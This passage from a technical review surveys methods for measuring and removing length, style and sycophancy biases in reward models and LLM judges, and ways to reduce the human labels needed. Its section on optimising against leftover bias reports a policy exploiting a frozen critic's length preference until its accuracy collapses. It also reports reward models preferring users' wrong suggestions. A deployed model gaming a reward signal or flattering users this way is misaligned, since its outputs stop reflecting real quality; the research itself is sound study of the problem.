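These reward models had little length bias, so there was little to gain from removing it. The obvious improvement is to subtract each prompt's average score before fitting the curve, so that only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the fit.

### Editing activations

Fein and colleagues' own method, mechanistic reward shaping, changes the reward model's internal activations instead of its scores. Just before computing a score, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over verbose responses, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then replace h with

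h − (p · h)p,

which removes everything that lies along p, and compute the score from what remains. If h were (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the model would compute the score from (0, 4).

To find the length direction, they had a language model solve GSM8K problems and then write much longer versions of its correct solutions, so the two sets differ in length but not in correctness. This requires knowing the right answers but not comparing responses. For the best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval, they needed only the lengths and used the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt.

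The table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one, before and after the correction. The concise solutions averaged 171 words, the verbose ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
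| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, was no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths. Its 84% accuracy with verbose solutions came from preferring longer text. The four newer models preferred shorter text and were 7 to 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. A length penalty would have made them worse. Removing the length direction reduced the gap to between 3 and 6 points.

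In the best-of-64 tests, this method reduced the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval. Its selections had an average length-controlled win rate of 51.1% against the uncorrected models' selections, but did clearly worse for the AllenAI model, at 46.2%. Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved by 3.6 points. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points.

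The correction also lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful loss because their statistical test allowed a drop of up to five points. That allowance is large when a correction may gain only one or two points.

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons in the reward model to reduce bias related to five features: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 labelled pairs from RewardBench, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. When the model scores a new response, they hold these neurons at their median values, so the neurons can no longer cause two responses to get different scores. They use the labels only to choose how many neurons to hold fixed, which came to 1.7% of all neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

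After DPO, both the length-controlled and the ordinary win rate rose in three of the four settings, by 1.5 to 4.4 points. With GRM, the longer response won 54.9% of training pairs before the correction and 51.7% after. With FsfairX, that share stayed at about 63%, yet the policies improved by around two points. A weaker length bias can't explain that improvement, which may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

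*SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It compares differently formatted versions of the same content to find the features that respond strongly and consistently to style, then suppresses them during scoring. The method needs no human preference labels, but it does need a sparse autoencoder that fits the reward model. The format features were mostly in the early layers, where Shinoda and colleagues also found most of their neurons.

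*SteerRM* tests its method mainly on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct response has the richer style in Easy pairs, the same style as the incorrect one in Normal pairs, and the plainer style in Hard pairs. Suppressing the format features raised accuracy on Hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, without lowering overall accuracy.

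### Retraining on the same labels

A developer can also remove a bias while training the reward model, which costs more computation but needn't require new preference labels. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* adds a penalty to the usual preference loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × information about the bias.

A small second network takes the reward model's internal representation of two responses and predicts a feature of the pair, such as which response is longer. The penalty measures how much better the network predicts that pair's feature than the features of other pairs. Training alternates between improving this network and changing the reward model so that the network's predictions get worse.

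Earlier penalties used the linear correlation between the feature and the score, which can miss a nonlinear bias. If a reward model prefers medium-length responses to both short and long ones, the linear correlation can be zero even though length strongly affects the score. The information penalty can still detect this bias. The paper reports less bias from length, formatting and sycophancy, and better policies than those from competing methods. A developer has to compute or label the feature for every training pair, which is trivial for length but much harder for sycophancy.

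In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues keep the usual loss but change the weight of each training pair. They train a reward model normally on about 74,500 pairs, then sample many slightly altered copies of it. If the copies that fit a pair better also do better on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard pairs. They calculate the smallest set of weight changes that should make the model better on Hard pairs and worse on Easy ones, and retrain from the start. About 5% of the pairs get a negative weight, and the method swaps the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

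For a 9-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. The method used no new training labels, but RM-Bench's labels determined the weights, so the RM-Bench scores are not an independent test. The gain on Hard pairs was 36 points for chat but 0.3 for code.

The worst side effect was on safe requests that a model should answer, where the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal. Accuracy on the Easy pairs of this type fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and they used this finding to design a finer target.

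### Comparing the methods on RM-Bench

Most of these methods have results on RM-Bench, although for different reward models. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | GRM | −2.7 | +5.6 | +1.0 |
| Length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +9.7 | +1.7 |
| Regression on length | GRM | −17.2 | +21.3 | +0.9 |
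| Regression on length | FsfairX | −28.8 | +30.3 | −0.1 |
| Fixing neurons | GRM | −0.5 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| Fixing neurons | FsfairX | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| *SteerRM*, best main result | Tulu 3 8B | −5.5 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| Reweighting, first target | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Reweighting, finer target | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |

A reward model can improve on Hard pairs, the gain papers tend to emphasise, simply by preferring plainer responses, but this lowers its accuracy on Easy pairs. A model that ignored style would do equally well on both. After regression on length, FsfairX scored 59.6% on Easy pairs and 80.1% on Hard pairs, so the correction replaced a preference for rich style with one for plain style. The difference between pooled and within-prompt trends probably contributed to this reversal.

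Overall accuracy is a better guide, and no method in the table raised it by more than 1.7 points. Accuracy on Normal pairs suggests a rough limit on that gain, because a model can't use style to choose between the responses in those pairs. FsfairX was 75.7% accurate on Normal pairs and 71.3% overall, so completely removing its style bias, with no other change, would raise overall accuracy by about 4.4 points. The finer reweighting target matched the length penalty's 1.7-point gain but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

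### Biases that remain in newer reward models

The four newer models in Fein and colleagues' study penalised admissions of uncertainty as well as long correct solutions. Across all five models, beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Removing a single direction eliminated almost all of this penalty.

Sycophancy was much harder to remove. The researchers selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The newer models preferred the wrong answer 24–58% of the time. For the AllenAI model on maths questions, removing the agreement direction raised this rate from 76% to 89%. On questions the model had got wrong, it also cut acceptance of the user's correct suggestions from 96% to 28%. The activations didn't cleanly separate helpful from harmful agreement, so removing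 one direction affected both.

All five reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but the smallest Skywork model's scores had a correlation of 0.37 with how typical a response was of Qwen 2.5 7B. This bias is harder to subtract than length bias because it depends on many features of the text at once.

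### Optimising against the leftover bias

A small leftover bias may do little harm in a benchmark but much more in training, where the policy can learn to exploit it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured this with a critic, a network that reinforcement learning normally uses to predict whether an attempt will succeed. They trained the critic on maths problems with automatically checked answers, froze it, and used its score as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy. The critic had never seen a preference label, but it had a bias towards shorter responses. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, its score had a correlation of −0.43 with length.

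Longer answers in their data were more often wrong, so the researchers estimated the effect of length separately for correct and incorrect answers. This keeps the part of the length trend that reflects correctness, which a method without labels can't do. They then trained four policies with different amounts of this correction. In the table, strength is the typical size of the correction relative to the score gap between right and wrong answers. Accuracy is measured on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, where the policy scored 21.2% before this training.

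| Strength of correction | Change in response length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy learned to write shorter answers when no correction was applied. The strongest correction made it write longer answers, and its accuracy reached a higher peak than that of a policy trained on verified answers (25.0%) before falling below where it started. The exact accuracies are uncertain because there were so few problems and only one run per setting, but the change in length closely followed the strength of the correction.

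The policies stopped drifting when Li and colleagues converted the corrected score into a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Raising a response's score further above the threshold earns no extra reward. They set the threshold using 512 responses with verified outcomes. In three runs of more than 300 steps, response length stayed within 13% of its starting value and accuracy didn't collapse. The correction was still necessary, since responses shrank by 20% in 100 steps when the threshold was applied to the uncorrected score.

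RLHF with a preference reward model may drift less than these runs, which had no KL penalty. A threshold would also be harder to set in RLHF, because a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero and its level can differ between prompts, whereas the critic's score estimates the chance of a correct answer. A developer could instead reward a response for beating a reference answer to the same prompt, but this would ignore how much better the response is.

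Response length is easy to monitor during training, but it isn't a sufficient warning. In the run with the strongest correction, length had a correlation of only −0.51 with accuracy on held-out problems. The number of times a response restated its answer had a stronger correlation, −0.87, and rose from about 2 to 68 as the policy got worse.

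## What bias correction assumes and how many trusted labels it needs

Length corrections that use no labels, such as Huang and colleagues' regression, assume that true quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers really are better, subtracting the trend between score and length removes real differences in quality from the scores. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that a developer can't determine from comparisons alone whether the assumption holds.

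### Two explanations for the same comparisons

Their proof is about language models that judge pairs of answers. Each answer i has its own quality θ_i and one measured feature x_i, for example 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge prefers answer a to answer b with probability

sigmoid(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ),

where c is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers and κ is its preference for the answer it sees first.

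Now pick any number δ, add δx_i to every answer's quality and subtract δ from c. The expression inside the sigmoid becomes

(θ_a + δx_a) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(x_a − x_b) + κ.

The δ terms cancel, so every comparison has the same probability as before. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one 73% of the time. The two might be equally good, with the judge giving elaboration a bonus of 1, or the elaborate answer might be better by 1 and the judge unbiased. No set of comparisons can distinguish these explanations, because both give the same probabilities for every other pair once the other elaborate answers' qualities shift by the same amount. The comparisons determine the apparent quality, θ + cx, but not θ and c separately. They also determine κ, because the judge can see the same pair in both orders.

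Fitting software will still return a value for c if the analyst adds a prior, a mild preference for small parameter values. When the prior on c is weak, the estimate is close to

Cov(apparent quality, x) / Var(x),

which is the slope of a regression of apparent quality on the feature. The model therefore blames bias for everything in apparent quality that rises with elaboration, just as the regression on length does. In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, simply regressing out length worked as well as the full model.

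They also checked the result on real verdicts from four judges. They changed c by up to 1 in either direction, refitted all the qualities each time, and measured how much worse the model fit the verdicts. The difference was 0.0000 nats in all 48 sets of answers, and it did not change when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold.

Collecting more comparisons from a biased judge doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a terse answer has a quality of 2.0 and an elaborate one has 1.5, but the judge adds 1 for elaboration. The judge then prefers the worse answer 62% of the time, however many comparisons it makes.

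### How far this applies to reward models

The proof lets each answer's quality vary independently, while a reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters. Those shared parameters still don't let preference labels separate quality from length bias. When the reward is modeled as quality(text) + bias(length), the labels constrain only the sum. A neural network can compute length from the text, so any multiple of length can move from the bias term to the quality term without changing the reward. A developer could build the quality term from features that can't express length. The labels would then determine the bias, but only because the developer had assumed that quality doesn't depend on length.

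A developer can compare a reward model with the people whose labels it learned from. The WorldPM results showed that more labels can slowly reduce a reward model's preference for length when it exceeds the labellers' own. But they can't reveal a bias that the labellers share, because a model that reproduces the bias perfectly also predicts their labels perfectly.

### When a correction helps and when it hurts

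The correction can make scores worse when the assumption is wrong. If answers with the feature are truly better by s and the judge adds a bonus of c, their scores rise by c + s, and the correction subtracts all of it. Scores that were too high by c become too low by s, so the correction reduces the error only if s is smaller than c. For example, if elaborate answers are truly better by 0.6 and the bonus is 1.0, subtracting 1.6 reduces the error from 1.0 to 0.6. If they are better by 1.5 and the bonus is 0.5, the error grows from 0.5 to 1.5.

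Xu and colleagues first tested the correction in a case where its assumption held. They combined true and false statements into 30 answers to a question about the Moon, then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to about half of the answers, regardless of quality. Exactly five answers contained only true statements. Recall is the share of those five that appear in the top five of the final ranking.

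For five fairly cheap judges, the correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32. Llama 3.1 8B's recall rose from 0.50 to 0.82. Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, already had perfect recall, so the correction could not improve it. Each of these was tested on only one to three sets of answers, and a harder task might have exposed some bias. The correction can also lower the recall of a judge that doesn't need it. Recall fell from 0.93 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred terse answers, and from 0.86 to 0.79 for a simulated judge with no bias.

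On existing datasets, the results were mixed. LLMBar contains human-labeled pairs of answers, some written so that the worse answer looks more appealing. On its Neighbor subset, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better in only 13% of pairs. Correcting for length and formatting raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86% on Neighbor and from 63% to 80% on another adversarial subset. On ordinary pairs, agreement barely changed (94% to 93%).

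This correction learned from the human labels, so it doesn't show that a correction without labels would have worked. The gain on Neighbor may also be less impressive than it looks, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored about 87%.

The label-free correction lowered recall on datasets where length correlated with quality. On SummEval, which has human ratings of news summaries, recall fell from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers per prompt, recall of the best two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Nectar's rankings come from GPT-4, which may itself overrate long answers, so some of the apparent harm there could be due to errors in the reference ranking.

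In simulations, the benefit of correction shrank steadily as quality and the feature became more correlated, and eventually turned into a loss. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 for a weak bias of 0.5 to 0.60 for a strong bias of 3. This fits the algebra, since a larger bias leaves more room for a mistaken correction to be an improvement. The algebra also implies that this threshold should change a lot with the spread of quality, but it hardly did, probably because recall depends only on which answers end up near the top. A developer can't look up a safe correlation for a new task, and measuring the correlation would require knowing true quality.

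Instructions meant to remove a judge's bias can also make it miss real differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, told language-model judges to ignore citations and source labels. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose a slightly less specific answer with citations up to 50.5% of the time. The strictest instructions cut this to zero. In another set of pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 cases, but the strict instructions turned many of these comparisons into ties.

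Testing only for correctness would have missed the loss, because the judges still chose the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other answer was plainly wrong. Zhao and colleagues recovered the distinction by splitting the task into two calls. The first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and evidence, and the second compared the records. The judges then picked the complete answer 96.5–100% of the time.

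### Testing a correction on anchor labels

Anchor labels can be used to test whether a correction helps without fully measuring true quality. Xu and colleagues take K pairs with trusted labels and turn the correction on only if the corrected model agrees with those labels at least as well as the original. The low rates at K = 5 suggest that in practice a tie left the correction off. They drew the anchors 100 times for each of 60 sets of answers, giving 6,000 decisions for each K.

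| Anchor labels | Turned on when it would help | Wrongly turned on | Recall where it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 34% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 51% | 0 | 0.74 |

Recall averaged 0.61 without correction and 0.85 with the correction always on. Ten anchors were enough to avoid harm in this experiment but captured only about 40% of the possible gain. The decisions were also not fully independent, because they came from only 60 separate sets of answers. No failures occurred, but the data are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 6% of sets.

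Ten labels won't be enough for most reward models, because their corrections have much smaller effects. Suppose the original and corrected scores pick different winners in 10% of pairs, and the correction is right in 60% of those. Accuracy then rises by 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.40), or two percentage points. Anchors where both scores pick the same winner don't help choose between the scores, so a developer should score a large pool of unlabelled pairs and pay for labels only where the winners differ. About 200 such labels give an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% from an even split. Randomly drawn pairs would require about 2,000. If 15% of the anchor labels are wrong, both numbers double.

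The trusted labels also have to come from people who don't share the bias. If the original labellers preferred padded answers, new labels from the same people under the same instructions would make the correction look harmful. Better instructions, more time and tools for checking facts cost more per label, but a few hundred labels are enough for the test, and the decision about whether to apply the correction can be reused for similar tasks.

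### Showing the same content at two lengths

A developer who controls how the answers are written can also break the mathematical tie. Xu and colleagues wrote each set of statements in a terse and an elaborate version and assumed that both had the same quality. When a judge compares the two, the quality terms cancel and the probability that the elaborate version wins is

sigmoid(c + κ) if it comes first, and sigmoid(c − κ) if it comes second.

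Averaging the two log-odds gives c. If the elaborate version wins 80% of the time when it is first and 65% when it is second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.62, so c is about 1.0 and κ about 0.4.

The earlier proof fails here because the same content now appears with two values of x, so adding δx to the qualities would give that content two different qualities. The table shows how strongly the verdicts constrained c, measured by how much the fit worsened when c moved by up to 1 from its best value.

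| Contents, each in two versions | Separate quality for each version | Shared quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

Both columns use the same verdicts. Even a loss of 10.8 nats means the data are about 50,000 times as likely under the best value of c as under the worst value tested.

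The method is even simpler for a reward model, which gives each version a score. The average difference between the long and short versions' scores measures how the model responds to added length, and calculating it requires no preference labels. This comparison also avoids the error Fein and colleagues found when they pooled scores across prompts, since both versions answer the same prompt.

The correction now assumes, though, that the two versions are equally good. That was reasonable for Xu and colleagues' short factual statements, although readers might still find the empty clauses annoying. When a language model expands an ordinary answer, it may add a useful example or a mistake. Some anchor labels on the paired versions would show whether people see a difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human choices on their rewritten pairs in much this way.

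Reformatting also shows how unstable a score is, even when nobody knows which version should score higher. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) measures how much a judge's scores change across such variants. It then shrinks the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that a similar change is unlikely to move the result beyond a chosen limit. The new scores had a correlation of 61–99% with the original rankings. This adjustment stops people from reading too much into small differences, but it doesn't show which answer is better, and noise that ignores the content only moves each decision closer to chance.

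### Public ratings as an anchor

The trusted labels can come from outside the company. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one. It summarises the votes as an Elo rating for each model, on the scale used in chess. The expected win rate of model A over model B, counting a tie as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

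*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to correct reward models that overrate a particular language model's answers. Its main example is Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data. Gemma's rating was 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's was about 1272, so the formula gives Gemma an expected win rate of 42% against GPT-4o-mini. The mismatch reported in the paper implies that Skywork's reward model gave it a win rate of about 79%.

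The method adds a constant Δ to the score of every Gemma answer and chooses Δ so that

average of sigmoid(Gemma's score + Δ − GPT-4o-mini's score) = 0.42.

If Gemma's lead were the same on every prompt, a 79% win rate would mean a lead of 1.32 and a 42% win rate would mean a deficit of 0.32, so Δ would be −1.65. The actual lead varies from prompt to prompt, so Zhu and colleagues find Δ numerically. GPT-4o-mini then wins every pair that Gemma had been winning by less than the size of Δ.

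They use the corrected scores to label pairs of answers to 20,000 prompts and train the reward model further on those pairs. To separate the effect of the correction from that of extra training, they also train a version on the same pairs with uncorrected labels. The table shows average accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Original | Trained on uncorrected labels | Trained on corrected labels |
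|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Uncorrected pairs changed accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, and corrected pairs raised it by 0.7. The largest gain was 1.6 points, for Skywork, which had overrated Gemma the most. BTRM, which had the smallest mismatch, became slightly less accurate.

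The reward model itself supplied the 20,000 additional uncorrected labels. Training a model on its own labels gives it almost no new information about what people want, so the small gain is weak evidence of how much buying human labels would help.

In another experiment, which did use human labels, Zhu and colleagues trained the Skywork model on 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Its RM-Bench accuracy fell from 69.9 to 60.4, and its safety score fell from 95.9 to 71.7. The votes covered many models and few can have involved Gemma, so they only partly reduced Gemma's advantage. The fall in accuracy probably has more to do with the mismatch between casual votes and this benchmark, so 55,000 carefully collected comparisons might not have lowered accuracy as much.

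CHARM depends on a great many human votes. The ratings are useful because they also draw on indirect evidence, such as how both models did against a third. Measuring Gemma's win rate against GPT-4o-mini directly, with a standard error of 1.5 points, would take about 1,100 votes. A developer gets the ratings free for public models but would have to pay for similar evidence about an internal one.

Small errors in the ratings seem to matter little. When newer ratings narrowed the gap between the two models from 57 points to 38, the expected win rate rose to 45%, but the corrected Skywork model's accuracy fell only from 71.5 to 71.4.

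Using one constant per language model is a coarse correction, however. In the uncorrected Skywork labels, emojis were 2.4 times as common in the winning answers as in the losing ones. After the correction they were 0.6 times as common, so the reward model would learn to score answers with emojis lower. The correction also brings the reward model into line with Arena voters, who aren't necessarily right about quality. Voters can share a bias towards a style, and their ratings would pass it on to the reward model.

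The corrected reward model produced a somewhat better policy. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on pairs labelled by each version of the Skywork model and tested it on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. By the benchmark's more lenient count of individual instructions, Qwen scored 72.1% before training, 72.3% with the original reward model and 74.5% with the corrected one. By the stricter count, the corrected version beat the original by only 0.6 points.

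### Can a judge reduce the number of anchor labels?

A developer who needs hundreds or thousands of anchors may want a language model to supply most of them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how many trusted labels this can save when the goal is to estimate one average, such as how often a model succeeds.

The basic method, prediction-powered inference, uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's average:

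estimate = judge's average on many answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers.

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers that people also checked, the judge passes 72% and the people pass 80%. The corrected estimate is 70% + (80% − 72%) = 78%.

A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, n human labels give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can do better with the same data.

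Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates succeeds. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed.

To see why, let f be the evaluated model's failure rate. The judge's errors are the failures it misses plus the good answers it wrongly flags. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, these errors add up to at least f. But f is made up of the failures the judge misses plus the failures it catches. The judge must therefore flag at least as many good answers as real failures, so when it reports a failure, it is right at most half the time. The most informative judge within this limit catches every failure and flags an equal number of good answers. Its squared correlation is

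ρ² = (1 − 2f) / (2(1 − f)),

which makes 1 / (1 − ρ²) equal to 2(1 − f). This is always below 2. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, the judge can make 1,000 human labels worth at most 1,600.

Actual savings were often smaller. On a multiple-choice knowledge test and on chatbot comparisons, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving, because a judge that approves nearly every answer will usually agree with people about a model that rarely fails.

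The limit rises when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could in principle make each human label as informative as four labels used without the judge.

The theorem concerns the precision of a single average, so it applies when a developer uses anchors to measure a reward model's accuracy or a policy's win rate. It doesn't limit how well a judge's labels can train a reward model, because training uses many pairs to learn which features of a text predict preference.

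The theorem also covers only unbiased estimates, so a method that accepts a little bias may get more from a small set of labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate together with how often the judge catches real failures and how often it flags good answers. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates, then find the values within those ranges that best explain all the human labels and judge verdicts. This prevents a few unusual labels from producing an absurd estimate of the judge's reliability.

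Their method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. Fitting it separately to answers on which the judge was more or less confident lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. Because mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, these gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more human labels. In the experiment with the larger gain, a 70-billion-parameter model judged the safety of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, a mismatch in ability that favours using a judge.

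If the assumed error rates are wrong, the result is biased no matter how many answers the judge checks. Shen and colleagues analyse a simpler version with fixed error rates and find that the false alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. If 5% of answers fail, a small mistake in that rate distorts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the rate at which the judge catches real failures. A developer testing a fairly good model should therefore include plenty of good answers in the anchors, to measure how often the judge wrongly flags them.

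## Getting more from each label

The curves so far describe labels collected all at once, on pairs chosen without regard to what the reward model has already learned. Changing both can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In a Google DeepMind experiment, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the policy that ordinary RLHF produced from 200,000. They put the reduction in earlier work at two- to fivefold.

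### Updating after every batch

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human labellers. It picked each winner at random according to Bradley–Terry probabilities. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated labeller to measure the policy's win rate against its starting point on 1,000 new prompts.

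The offline baseline is ordinary RLHF, with all the labelled responses coming from the starting policy. The online method instead repeats a short cycle:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The simulated rater compares two of the sixteen.
3. The reward model trains on the 64 new labels.
4. The policy trains against the updated reward model.

The labels therefore always concern responses that the policy writes now. In the policy's update, the weight on making response Y more likely, after a comparison with Y′, is

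P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number. Each pair enters in both orders. If the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of winning, the weights without ε are +0.3 for Y and −0.3 for Y′. With an ε of 0.05, they become +0.35 and −0.25. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent versions.

Without the extra ε, which the paper calls an "affirmative nudge", the policy improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version avoided the collapse but gave a worse policy than the nudge did. The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works. One plausible reason is that a response's log-probability can fall without limit, and the probability it loses may go to text that the reward model has never scored. The nudge shifts training towards raising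 probabilities.

### Choosing the pair to label

The full method also chooses which two of the sixteen responses to compare. The reward model has a main scoring network and an ensemble of 100 small ones that take the same internal representation of the text as input. Each small network starts from different random weights and includes a random part that stays fixed, so their scores differ where the labels do not yet determine the score. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the model's size.

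Sixteen responses make 120 pairs. For each pair, every ensemble member predicts the probability that one response wins, and the method sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Suppose half the members predict 0.9 for one pair and half predict 0.1, while all of them predict 0.5 for another. Both pairs have an average prediction of 0.5, but the variance is 0.16 for the first and 0 for the second. A label on the first pair helps show which half of the ensemble is right. A label on the second would add little information, because every member already predicts that people are evenly divided.

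In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Asghari and colleagues also ran the online method with random pairs, and a periodic method that retrained everything after every 25,600 labels. Both did much better than offline training, and choosing the pairs improved the results further. But Asghari and colleagues report the label savings only for the full method, so the tenfold figure doesn't show how much comes from online updates and how much from pair selection.

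The comparison between random and chosen pairs is fairly well controlled, because the update rules are nearly the same. The comparison between offline and online training is less well controlled, because for every 64 labels the online method updates the policy on 512 ordered pairs, while the offline method uses 128. Half of the 512 come from prompts that nobody labelled, and most consist of the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses. Some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than fresher labels.

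Human labellers would also have to return each batch quickly. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each round can start only after the previous one ends. The contract Lambert describes delivers labels weekly for six weeks, which allows about six rounds. A developer with such a contract could use something like the periodic method, but should expect a smaller saving.

Because the simulated rater also judged the results, the experiment can't show whether the policy learned the rater's biases along with its preferences. A method that learns the labellers' preferences faster would presumably learn their shared biases faster too, so the saving in labels should add to any gain from correcting those biases.

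Probability calibration can change which pairs are selected for labeling. Suppose an ensemble is split evenly between score gaps of −1 and +1 on a close pair, and between 2 and 6 on a lopsided one. The predicted preference probability has a higher variance for the close pair, 0.053 against 0.003. Calibrating with a temperature of 4 divides the gaps by 4 and reverses the order, with variances of 0.004 for the close pair and 0.010 for the lopsided one.

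### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion labels offline. They fitted the win rate after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

using separate values of a and b for each method. The win rate is 0.5 when n = a, and the shortfall from a perfect win rate then shrinks by a factor of 2^b with each doubling of the labels.

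The projected saving grows so fast because, when the two curves are set equal, the number of offline labels that matches n online labels is proportional to n raised to the power b(online)/b(offline). This power is about 2.2 if 20,000 online labels match 200,000 offline labels and a million match a billion. If the power were 1.8, with the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

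The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each. The projection therefore extends the online curve about five times beyond the data and the offline curve 5,000 times.

The fitted curve looks very different from the law for comparisons fixed in advance, in which gold reward grows like √log M, but the two are close relatives. If the policy beats its starting point by the same score gap on every prompt, that gap is log(w / (1 − w)). Once the win rate is high, the fitted curve makes this approximately

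log 2 + b log(n/a).

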